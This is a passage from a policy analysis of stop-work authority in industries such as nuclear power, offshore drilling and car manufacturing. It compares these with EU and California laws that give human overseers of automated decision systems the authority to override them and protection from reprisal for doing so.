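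This deals with output pressure through the choice of who an inspector reports to. If her boss is the manager responsible for finishing on time, every defect she finds is bad news for the person who rates her. The discharge nurse is in that position because the managers who want the bed also rate her.

Criterion I does not mention a power to stop work, however, and an inspector who can only identify problems and recommend solutions needs someone else to act. The power to stop appears in Criterion X, which covers hold points, stages beyond which work may not continue without the consent of a designated representative who witnesses or inspects the work. NQA-1, an industry standard, goes further than Criterion I. The excerpt published by EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, also requires that quality staff be free to ensure that a defective item stays under control until someone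 has dealt with the defect.

At a hold point, work waits until someone approves it, whereas on an ordinary job it continues until someone objects. An inspector who is unsure can therefore keep the work waiting by not signing. If the hospital treated discharge as a hold point, the man recovering from bowel surgery would stay on the ward until the nurse approved his release. She might still come under pressure to approve it, but the hospital would need her to act, whereas now it can discharge him if she does nothing.

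Nuclear workers also have legal protection from reprisal. Under section 50.7 of the federal regulation *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (eCFR), an employer may not fire an employee, or worsen her pay or conditions, because she reported a possible violation, testified about one or refused to take part in an illegal practice after pointing out that it was illegal. She has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate her and pay lost wages and damages. The NRC can separately fine the company or suspend or revoke its license.

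Reporting a violation does not make an employee immune from discipline for other, legitimate reasons. This is sensible because otherwise anyone who expected to be fired for poor work could save their job by filing a report. But it means many cases depend on the employer's motive, which is hard to prove because an employer that wants to fire an inspector for reporting violations is unlikely to put that reason in writing.

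The protection also centers on violations of nuclear law. An employee who stops lawful work because it looks dangerous is less clearly protected. The same gap would matter to people who oversee automated systems, because a system's recommendation to discharge a patient can be legal and still be wrong.

On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed letting license holders choose a new quality assurance framework in place of Appendix B. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes this as a voluntary Appendix T, with requirements scaled to the safety significance of each part of a plant. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If a company switches, its inspectors' independence will depend on what the new appendix requires.

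### Stop-work authority offshore

On April 20, 2010, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both already had policies that let any worker stop work.

Earlier that day the crew had tested whether the well was sealed. They lowered the pressure inside it and watched for any sign that oil or gas was pushing in. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, though a sealed well would have shown none. Members of the crew blamed the heavy fluid in the pipes, an explanation investigators later rejected. The crew took a second reading on a different pipe, saw nothing wrong, and carried on.

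Fear may have played a part. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster described a survey from the month before, in which 46% of the crew members questioned thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the question was about other people's fears, and the reviewers who ran the survey also found the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. The people running the test seem to have convinced themselves that it had succeeded. If so, protection from reprisal would have done little to make them stop, because they believed the well was safe. The rig's problem would then be closer to that of office B in the earlier example, where staff miss errors, than to that of office C, where they notice errors and keep quiet.

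In 2013 the US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, made stop-work authority a legal requirement. Its director, Jim Watson, said the rule was needed to embed a safety culture deeper in the industry, according to Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II*.

Under section 250.1930 in the eCFR, operators must give every worker the power and the duty to stop a job or refuse a task that poses an imminent risk. Workers must be able to do this "without fear of reprisal". A risk counts if it could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, so a worker can stop a job that endangers only other people or the sea. Anyone who receives an order to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job then makes sure it stops in an orderly way.

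Offshore, restarting work is harder than stopping it. Only the person with "ultimate work authority", whom the operator must designate in advance, can decide that the danger is over, and someone must put that decision in writing as soon as practicable. In Poland's job centres, by contrast, counsellors had to write a justification when they departed from the software.

The rule does less to protect workers from reprisal. Operators must train new personnel in the stop-work procedure and review it at every safety meeting, but section 250.1930 gives a worker who suffers reprisal no way to get her job back. An inspector can check training records much more easily than he can find out whether anyone on the rig is afraid of reprisal.

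### Toyota's cord

A Toyota assembly worker can pull the cord above the line without being sure that anything is wrong. She might have dropped a bolt, fallen behind or noticed a door that doesn't quite fit. A chime sounds, a board shows which station needs help, and a team leader walks over. The car keeps moving until it reaches the end of the station. If they fix the problem by then, the leader pulls the cord again and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise the line stops there until they fix it.

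The first pull is therefore a request for help, and a needless one wastes little more than the leader's walk. In the override threshold, this means that both the penalty for a mistaken override (*Ko*) and the time an override takes (*t*) are small. The penalty for letting an error through (*Kf*) may also be higher than in a hospital, because the worker at the next station could spot the bad door a minute later. With invented values of 1 for *Ko*, 0 for *t* and 4 for *Kf*, a worker has reason to pull the cord once she thinks the chance of a defect is more than 20%.

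The cord depends on how team leaders respond and on whether workers believe they can stop the line without losing their jobs, rather than on any special stop-work law. At NUMMI, a factory that Toyota and General Motors opened together in California in 1984, the company promised the union that it would avoid layoffs except in severe economic conditions. Most of the workers came from a General Motors plant on the same site that had closed two years earlier with a poor reputation for quality. Within a few years, their cars were about as good as those from Toyota's plants in Japan. The new management had also changed the training, the teams and nearly everything else, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the cord.

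| | Who may stop work | Is consent needed? | Who may restart it | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's master | The master | No | The master | Ban on interference with the decision |
| Nuclear quality staff | The designated representative, at hold points | No, and work can't pass without theirs | The representative, by consenting | Reinstatement, back pay and damages for protected activities |
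| Offshore workers | Anyone, if the risk is imminent | No | The holder of ultimate work authority | A promise of no reprisal, with no remedy in the stop-work section |
| Toyota line workers | Anyone on the line | No | The team, once the problem is fixed | Company practice |

Unlike the discharge nurse, these people don't need a supervisor's consent to stop work. Their protection from reprisal varies much more, and a broad power to stop doesn't always come with strong protection. Offshore workers can stop almost any dangerous job but have only a promise against reprisal, while nuclear quality staff have a legal remedy but can hold up work only at certain points.

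### Why workers with the authority don't stop

People with stop-work authority often keep working, and fear is only one of the reasons. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that whether workers stop depends on the circumstances of the work as well as on individual willingness.

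Some focus group participants worried about how others would respond if they stopped a job. Workers could also disagree about how risky a job was, doubt that others would find them credible, or lack the experience or job security to object. Support from management and the team helped, as did a formal policy that workers could cite as their reason for stopping. Focus groups are good for learning what discourages people, but they can't establish how often each concern leads someone to continue a dangerous job.

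A stop-work policy can also be used against the people it is meant to help. In their review of earlier research, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) explain in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* that employers often have workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. The pledge turns a permission into an obligation, and after an accident management can ask the worker why she broke it. She is then in the same double bind as the discharge nurse. *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a student thesis, also concludes that these schemes work differently in practice from how companies advertise them, but it is based on six interviews, which are too few to show how common that is.

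Havinga and colleagues then found a workplace where people often stopped work. For three months, the lead researcher studied a water utility by going out with six of the crews that repair burst mains, leaking pipes and broken valves. The work involves traffic, heavy machinery, pressurized water, sewage and sometimes asbestos. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew. On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job.

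Stopping was easy because it was a normal way to get the job done. When a crew arrived and found that a job needed a bigger team or different tools, it told the schedulers, who sent someone else. The crew didn't have to convince anyone. Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired, without being punished for it. One operator called the company's safety slogan, "Zero harm", just a motto, but said "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

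The crews' official checklists had much less effect. Nearly every crew said that at least one checklist contained items that were impossible to comply with. Some crews ticked these items and others left them blank, but they all did the work in much the same way, because any replacement crew would face the same requirement. The researcher saw only one checklist requirement lead to a stop. A job turned out to be inside a railway corridor, where the crew needed someone to watch for trains. The operator called the schedulers without opening the checklist, and the job could wait until they had arranged an observer.

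Crews were more reluctant to stop when stopping would hurt someone. They felt more pressure to continue when customers had no water, and disliked leaving an open hole in a street. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they usually carried on. Operators at the most remote depot, who were more likely to hear what had happened to jobs they handed over, talked most about the strain that handing over jobs put on colleagues. Nobody at this workplace punished people for stopping, but their power to stop still depended on having spare crews.

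The study covered one utility and counted any job that a crew left, or considered leaving, unfinished at the assigned time. Many of these decisions were about tools or the length of a shift, so we can't infer that the same crews would defy a manager who insisted on a dangerous job. But the study does show that crews with somewhere to send a job can stop work often without a special policy or training in assertiveness.

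### Training people to speak up

Airlines led other industries in training junior staff to challenge their superiors. After accidents in which a copilot had noticed a problem but failed to press the point, they introduced crew resource management, a form of teamwork training that at first strongly emphasized assertiveness. Some of these programs made people more willing to challenge a superior during training exercises. But the research that Havinga and colleagues review has not found that crew resource management as a whole improves safety, in aviation or elsewhere. Airline accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that people who speak up in a classroom will do so at work.

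A randomized trial with practising anesthesiologists, published in 2016 by Daniel Raemer and colleagues, also had disappointing results. Participants took part in a simulated operation in which colleagues did things the participants should have challenged. Those who had already attended a workshop on speaking up challenged their colleagues no more often than those who had not yet attended it.

One explanation is that speaking up depends as much on the listener as on the speaker. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors. This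 was a correlation, and teams that are already doing well may find it easier to be open.

In an earlier study, Edmondson found higher recorded rates of medication errors in better-led hospital units, though she had expected the opposite. Nurses in those units were probably more willing to report mistakes. Override counts could similarly mislead a hospital that uses them to measure oversight, since a ward with many overrides might have worse software or nurses who feel free to object.

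Psychological safety also has to cover mistaken decisions to stop. David Woods, who studies how organizations cope with surprises, argued in 2006 that an organization should support people who stop work for safety reasons even when they turn out to be wrong. The water utility came close to this, because a crew that handed over a job didn't have to prove it was right to do so. At Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, anyone who wanted to stop after the pressure test would have had to tell more senior colleagues that their reading of it was wrong.

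### What happens to people who suffer reprisal

Legal protection helps workers only if they can use it. A nuclear worker who complains of reprisal has to show that her protected activity contributed to the employer's action against her. The employer can then defend itself with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without that activity. This standard is relatively favorable to the employee because the employer has the harder burden of proof.

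Even so, whistleblowers who complained to the Department of Labor had a favorable outcome in only a minority of the cases closed in fiscal year 2007, according to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Most of those favorable outcomes were settlements, which may bring an employee some money without giving her the job back. The cases came from many industries, and some complaints surely had little merit, so the low success rate doesn't mean that the department usually gets them wrong. But a worker who is deciding whether to stop a job would probably lose if she had to file a complaint.

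The auditors found the department's records too unreliable to show how long investigations took. Congress has allowed nuclear workers to take a complaint to federal court if the department hasn't reached a final decision within a year, but a worker without savings may have to find another job long before then. The remedy may still deter some employers, but it doesn't guarantee that an employee can object safely, because she may bear large losses before it helps her.

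A regulator can also act against pressure before anyone loses a job. In September 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA authorizes a group of Boeing employees to decide on its behalf whether aircraft meet the required standards. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the group had pressured a member of the group to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

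The Boeing employee's approval worked like a hold point, because the company had to persuade someone to give it. This put the schedule pressure on one person, but it also made that pressure visible, which it rarely is when work continues by default. The FAA could treat the interference itself as a violation, without the employee first having to be fired, file a complaint and prove a motive. The proposed fine also covered hundreds of other quality violations and was small compared with the price of an airliner, so it may not change how much a late delivery matters to managers.

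### What makes people use the power

People use the power to stop every day where stopping is ordinary. Toyota's workers and the water crews don't have to prove that something is wrong, and when they stop, somebody helps them or takes over the job. On the Deepwater Horizon, stopping was reserved for danger, so a worker who stopped the job would have been declaring that colleagues were about to cause a disaster. Most people will want to be very sure before they do that. A power reserved for emergencies is still worth having, because a ship in a storm can't be handed to another crew, but an organization shouldn't expect it to catch everyday errors.

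A written right to stop work seems to matter less than how the last person who used it was treated. The evidence for this comes mostly from interviews and observation, and no study has compared similar workplaces that differ only in how managers respond. The claim fits what the utility's operators said about tired colleagues and what the focus groups said about support from management. A legal remedy is more useful as a backstop for workers who were treated badly after using the right.

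Changing the default so that a step can't go ahead without someone's consent also helps, provided that person has time to check. A nuclear inspector with one weld to examine can refuse to sign until she has done so. A counsellor in a Polish job centre had only a few minutes for each interview and much less chance to examine a profile, so her consent would have been a weaker safeguard.

### How far the comparison with automated systems holds

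Stopping dangerous work differs from overriding an automated system in two ways, which weakens the comparison. A benefits officer is less likely to notice a wrong risk score than a trench worker is to notice rising water, because a wrong score looks like any other number. The officer also has less to lose by ignoring the danger, because the score harms someone else, whereas the trench worker could drown.

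The override threshold shows how much the second difference could matter. In the earlier example, a nurse without any relief needed to be 92% sure that the software was wrong. Suppose a worker stands to lose as much by stopping as the nurse did by overriding, but could lose a leg by going ahead with an unsafe job, so that *Kf* is 100 instead of 2. Her threshold is then 11/110, or 10%. Workers who fear injury therefore need much less protection from reprisal before they will stop. A stop-work policy that is barely adequate on a building site could fail completely in a benefits office, where a wrong decision doesn't injure the person making it.

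Some safety laws treat danger to other people separately. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Who can cease work?* explains that workers there may stop work they believe is unsafe or would expose them to a serious risk. Trained health and safety representatives may also direct a worker to stop when the work would seriously endanger that worker "or any other person". This second power is closer to what an overseer needs, though a wrongly refused benefit might not count as a safety risk. It wouldn't count under the offshore rule unless it threatened someone's life or health.

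Nuclear quality staff are a better comparison than oil workers for people who oversee automated systems. A hidden flaw in a weld may harm strangers years later, and the inspector is in no more danger than anyone else. To compensate, the industry gives her written acceptance criteria and test equipment, and has someone other than the welder do the inspection. She can point to a measurement when a manager objects. Allegheny County's call workers could similarly point to the original case records, but nobody could have measured whether a Polish jobseeker belonged in profile II or profile III. Independence from the schedule helps an overseer form her own view, but that view is harder to defend when there is no agreed way to tell that a recommendation is wrong.

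How often workers need to override also matters. A ship's master may overrule the company a few times in a career, while a nurse might disagree with software several times in a shift. For such frequent decisions, the water utility is the better model. The discharge nurse could pass a doubtful case to a colleague with time to examine it, without first proving the software wrong and without affecting her rating. As at the utility, this would work only if the hospital had a colleague to spare.

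Halting an automated system also raises the problem of when to restart it. An offshore manager can often see or measure whether a gas leak has stopped, but a fault in a scoring system may remain after the software restarts normally, and every score may look plausible. If the manager who needs the output decides alone that the fault is gone, that manager has the final say on a danger nobody present can see. For such systems, a hold point makes more sense than the offshore arrangement, with someone outside the production line checking a sample of new scores before the software goes back into use.

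## Which laws give overseers authority and protection?

The stop-work rules for ships, nuclear plants and oil rigs don't cover a nurse who disagrees with discharge software. She has to rely on newer laws on automated systems. Several require deployers to give overseers authority, but very few prohibit deployers from punishing overseers for using it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gives overseers both authority and protection. It applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organize work through an app and use automated systems to manage the people who do it. Article 10(2) requires that the staff who oversee these systems have the "competence, training and authority" they need, "including for overriding automated decisions". It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and "other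 adverse treatment" for doing this job.

Suppose a delivery company's software suspends a courier for suspected fraud, and a reviewer finds that his phone had only lost signal. She can restore his account, and the company may not fire or discipline her for doing so. The protection doesn't depend on her being right, so it should cover an honest mistake. A court might still decide that a reviewer who restores every account without reading the files isn't exercising her function.

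"Other adverse treatment" probably includes a lower rating. If so, a platform company can't set these overseers an adherence target. If the directive applied to hospitals, the discharge nurse's hospital could not rate her as it does.

Article 10(2) also addresses time indirectly, by requiring the company to provide "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight. A company could try to meet this staffing rule with a large team on a tight quota. Even so, it is rare for a single paragraph to cover authority, time and protection.

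The protection covers people charged with "oversight and evaluation" of automated decisions, but it is less clear who belongs to that group. Article 10(5) separately requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and Article 11 requires a contact person who has authority and can explain decisions to workers. Neither provision repeats the protection, so a company could argue that the employee who signs off on suspensions is not one of the overseers in Article 10(2). That would be strange, since she is the person most likely to override the software, but it may take a court to rule it out.

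The directive also gives overseers no power to halt a system, though they can restore accounts one by one. The company decides whether to stop the software. If oversight shows that the software has infringed workers' rights or creates a high risk of discrimination, the company must take the necessary steps, which can include switching it off.

### Enforcement and a missed deadline

An overseer who suffers reprisal would have trouble using the directive's remedies, because most of them are for couriers and drivers. Article 23 prohibits companies from dismissing "persons performing platform work" for exercising their rights. If such a person presents facts suggesting this happened, the company has to prove that it had another reason for the dismissal. Article 18 gives the same group a right to compensation. A salaried reviewer at the company is not in that group, so she would have to enforce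 her protection through ordinary national employment law, perhaps with the burden of proof on her.

Article 21 would help her because it requires that courts be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence in any proceedings about the directive. Evidence of an employer's motive is usually in the employer's files.

Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of the articles on automated management. They can impose fines up to the maximum in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company would surely argue that firing an overseer is an employment matter. Even if the authority disagreed and fined the company, the money would go to the state and the overseer would still be out of work.

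EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to turn the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reported on the Hungarian news site 444 that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

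This delay leaves overseers without protection because a directive binds governments, and under the EU Court of Justice's case law an employee can't enforce one directly against a private employer. A reviewer at a platform company in Berlin therefore can't yet rely on Article 10(2) if her manager disciplines her for restoring an account. The court can fine countries that are late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a different directive, on whistleblower protection.

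About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, but Article 10(2) protects only the much smaller number who check the software that manages those workers.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many more overseers. Its human oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring staff, managing workers and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to build these systems so that an overseer can override or halt them. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

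The EU AI Act has no clause against punishing an overseer for an override. Its provision on reprisal, Article 87, extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of the act. Overriding a system isn't the same as reporting an infringement, and software can be wrong about a claimant without infringing the act.

The EU adopted the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive in 2024, and both require, in almost the same words, that overseers have competence, training and authority. The AI Act also requires that they have support, but only the directive requires that they be protected from reprisal. Legislators almost certainly knew that overseers could face reprisal, but different committees and ministries worked on the two laws, so we can't infer that anyone deliberately left protection out of the AI Act.

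A lawyer for an overseer could argue that "necessary support" includes protection, since a manager who marks her down for each override is giving her little support. The argument is reasonable but would probably do little to protect her job. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources and activities for oversight, and a deployer would say that this covers its rating scheme. A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but the act gives an overseer who has lost her job no right to get it back.

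The act allows member states to adopt laws more favorable to workers, so a country already writing Article 10(2) into its national law could extend the same protection to benefits officers and recruiters.

The oversight duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems used in listed fields such as employment and benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates.

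### Authority to change a decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A deployer can avoid the restriction by having a person take part in the decision, but that person's role must be real. In guidelines finalized in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that the oversight must be more than a token gesture and should come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

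The deployer therefore has its own legal reason to give reviewers authority. If a reviewer can't change the outcome, the decision counts as automated, and the deployer may make it only on certain grounds, such as the affected person's explicit consent. Article 22 gives the reviewer no rights of her own. A driver can complain under it if she fails to restore his account, but she can't complain that her manager stopped her from restoring it.

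Courts have looked beyond formal authority to what reviewers do in practice. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's closure of several drivers' accounts was little more than a symbolic act. Later that year the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

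These rulings could help overseers indirectly. If a company lowers reviewers' ratings whenever they disagree with the software, a driver's lawyer can use the rating scheme as evidence that the human review was a token gesture. The company would then have a financial reason to drop the scheme. But this depends on the driver finding out about the scheme and a lawyer seeing why it matters.

### A protected officer

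The GDPR gives one employee, the data protection officer, strong protection from reprisal. Public authorities and many companies in the EU must appoint an officer to advise them on data protection and monitor their compliance. Under Article 38(3), the organization may not instruct the officer on how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalize her for doing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management, and the organization must give her the resources she needs.

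The data protection authorities read "penalize" broadly. In their guidelines on these officers, penalties include delayed promotion, the loss of benefits that other employees receive, and even a threat, if it relates to the officer's work. Under such a rule, an adherence target would be unlawful as soon as the hospital announced it.

The Court of Justice has ruled on how far this protection goes. In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company dismissed its data protection officer after deciding to outsource the work. German law allowed dismissal only for a serious cause, a stricter rule than the GDPR's. The court accepted the German rule, but said that national law can't force an organization to keep an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or doesn't do the job properly. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the officer also chaired the company's works council, which represents employees.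 The court held that an officer may not have another role that involves deciding why and how the organization processes personal data.

Both limits would suit overseers. The first addresses the worry that protection shields incompetence, because the officer's protection doesn't cover doing the job badly. The second would stop a hospital from appointing a manager who needs beds freed up as the protected overseer of its discharge software.

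The officer is an incomplete model, though, because she is protected but lacks authority. She can advise a hospital that its use of patient data is unlawful, but the GDPR gives her no power to stop it. An organization also needs only one such officer, while a hospital may have hundreds of nurses who oversee software for part of each shift. No employer would accept hundreds of employees it could hardly discipline, so it makes more sense to protect nurses when they override the software than to give each of them a protected office.

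### How California narrowed AB 2575

In 2026, California's legislature tried to protect workers who override automated systems. Liz Ortega, the Assembly member who described health workers' double bind, introduced Assembly Bill 2575 that February with backing from the state's nurses' union and labor federation.

Her original bill would have covered nearly all hardware and software used for medical or nursing purposes, required hospitals to disclose how their AI tools worked, and banned technology that limited a worker's professional judgment. It would also have prohibited reprisal against a worker who overrode the technology, asked to override it, or complied with it.

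Industry groups objected that the bill would cover note-taking and scheduling software, as well as image-screening tools that radiologists have used for years. Ortega agreed to amendments described in *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments removed the ban on limiting professional judgment and restricted the bill to software that informs clinical decisions. They also narrowed the protection to reprisals "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on, the output".

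The amendments also removed protection for a worker's *request* to override. This matters for the discharge nurse, who needs her supervisor's consent. If the supervisor refuses her request and the hospital then marks her down as difficult, protection for overrides would not cover her, because she has not overridden anything. In the 2023 union survey, more nurses needed permission to override than could do it on their own.

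Legislators later removed the disclosure rules too. The final text of AB 2575 had two parts, one for workers who suffer reprisal and one for patients who sue.

### What "based solely" would have meant

The final bill would have barred a hospital from retaliating or discriminating against a worker providing direct patient care solely because she had overridden or relied on clinical decision software. She would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow her employer's written policies, except any policy that required her to defer to the software or refrain from overriding it.

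The word "solely" would have made dismissals hard to challenge. Suppose the discharge nurse overrides the software on Monday, is late on Tuesday and loses her job on Friday. If the hospital persuades the state's Labor Commissioner that the lateness was part of the reason, the override wasn't the sole reason and her claim fails. A nuclear worker in the same position would have an easier case, because she would only have to show that her protected activity contributed to the dismissal.

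The bill would have been much stronger against an adherence target. The discharge nurse's rating falls each time she disagrees with the software, whether or not she is ever late, so the override alone causes each drop. The hospital could still have argued that a lower rating is too minor to count as retaliation or discrimination. Her hospital's consent rule is a harder case because it lets her override the software once somebody agrees. A lawyer could plausibly argue either way about whether such a rule makes her "refrain from overriding".

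Protecting reliance as well as overrides was fair, since both halves of the double bind are unfair to the worker, but it would also have weakened the incentive to override. In the earlier example of a nurse's override threshold, protecting mistaken overrides cut *Ko*, her penalty for them, from 10 to 2, which lowered the threshold to 0.75. If protecting reliance also cut *Kf*, her penalty for following bad advice, from 2 to 1, the threshold would rise to (2 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 1, and a nurse who thought only of her own position would never override. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because the bill restrained only employers, and a nurse who let a patient come to harm would still face the licensing board and her own conscience.

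A worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who could have cited or sued the employer. The Commissioner could also have ordered temporary relief before the investigation ended, which would have helped a worker without savings.

The bill's other part dealt with lawsuits by patients. California law already bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have barred hospitals and developers from arguing that a worker's failure to override the system was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends their own liability entirely. Defendants could still have argued that the worker shared the fault.

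### The hospitals' objection

A coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers opposed the bill throughout. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators dated August 18, argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision. The letter added that providers would face liability if they responded to a clinician's mistake with peer review or discipline, leaving them unable to deal with harmful overrides.

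"Unrestrained authority" is a poor description of the bill that reached the governor. Ortega replied in Capitol Weekly that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care, and she planned amendments to make clear that employers could discipline staff for other reasons. The legislature amended the bill three times after the coalition sent its letter, and the final text allowed the Labor Commissioner to consider evidence that an employer had acted because a worker fell short of her duties.

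The objection is stronger when the override and the mistake are the same act. Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert without examining the patient, the patient dies, and the hospital fires her. The hospital would say it fired her for failing to examine him, and she would say it was for the override. To decide between them, somebody has to judge whether a competent nurse would have dismissed that alert.

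After the veto, the California Hospital Association still said the bill would have prevented a hospital from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". The bill was intended to do that for some overrides. A nurse can examine a patient carefully, override the software for good reasons and still be wrong. If the hospital could punish her whenever a patient came to harm, she would be protected only when she turned out to be right, which she can't know when she makes the decision.

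### The veto

The Assembly approved the final version on August 31 by 51 votes to 16. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, the last day he could act on it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, he objected that the retaliation provisions would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are beyond that office's expertise. He did not discuss the clause on lawsuits in his veto message, so his view of it is unknown.

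The drafters had tried to address this concern in the final text by requiring the Commissioner to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. Federal labor officials handling nuclear workers' complaints make a similar distinction. They can find that a company punished an inspector for her report without deciding whether the weld was sound. But the governor's concern was valid for cases like the missed sepsis alert, because an official deciding whether "substandard care" was the real reason for a dismissal will naturally ask whether the care was substandard.

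His objection does not apply to adherence targets, because an official could enforce a ban on them, as with pharmacy quotas, without judging any clinical decision. A shorter bill that banned both adherence targets and policies that require deference would have avoided his objection. It could have left disputed dismissals to a body with clinical members.

The veto left existing employment and licensing law unchanged, but it also left nurses without specific protection for overriding unsafe AI. National Nurses United overstated the effect when it said, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override such systems. The governor had already vetoed an earlier bill on health workers' rights and health information technology in September 2022, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 858* (2022).

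The legislature can overturn a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. In the 80-seat Assembly, that means 54 votes, three more than the bill received. Supporters are more likely to try again under the next governor, since this was the last regular session of Newsom's term.

### What California signed instead

Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had promoted. Both bills he vetoed would have protected health care workers.

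Of the laws he did sign, Assembly Bill 1979 is the closest to AB 2575. When software informs a patient's care, the law obliges the facility to do what it reasonably can to let licensed clinicians judge for themselves, and it bars AI from independently performing work reserved for license holders. According to the California Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), a stricter April version would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision relied solely on the software and that a professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision.

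The discharge nurse could make a good argument that an adherence target is incompatible with reasonable steps to preserve her judgment, and a regulator might accept it. AB 1979 requires the hospital to respect her judgment. But as Nonalgorithmic points out, the proposed protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm did not become law. Those protections, in AB 2575, would have limited what the hospital could do to her for exercising that judgment.

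Senate Bill 947, which Newsom also signed, restricts employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire people. In 2025 he had vetoed an earlier bill that would have prohibited employers from relying "solely" on software for such decisions. According to the National Law Review, he vetoed it because its restrictions were "overly broad". Both bills were written for the workers subject to these decisions. A manager who rejects software's recommendation to fire someone is also an overseer, and she may need as much protection as the worker if her own boss wanted the dismissal.

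The Right to Override Act, a bill pending in Congress, would provide remedies and limit the sharing of data about overrides. Those limits matter because a manager can set an adherence target using only a log of who overrode the software and how often. But a hospital needs the same log to find faults in the software. A sensible rule would let the hospital's safety staff study overrides while withholding individual counts from the managers who rate the nurses. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

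### Reporting a problem and acting on it

Many laws already protect employees who report problems. In California, for example, a health facility may not retaliate against a nurse for complaining to it about the quality of care. If the facility knew about the complaint and punishes her within 120 days of it, the law presumes retaliation. A discharge nurse who writes to her hospital that its software is sending sick people home therefore has good protection, but she may have none if she overrides the software to keep one of those patients in the hospital.

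Laws on AI follow the same pattern. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Their company may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law protects an employee who halts a system herself only if a court treats the halt as part of her report.

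The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It forbids reprisals, including negative performance assessments. Once a person shows that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the employer has to justify what it did. An overseer would want the same rules to cover her decisions to override a system, but they apply only to disclosures.

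| | Must the overseer have authority? | Is there protection for an override? | Is there protection for a report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if reporting is part of the overseer's job |
| AI Act | Yes | No | Yes, for infringements of the act |
| GDPR rules on data protection officers | No, the officer advises | No | Yes, as part of the officer's tasks |
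| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Partly, since it set aside policies requiring deference | Yes, if the override was the sole reason for the reprisal | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes, for covered employees |

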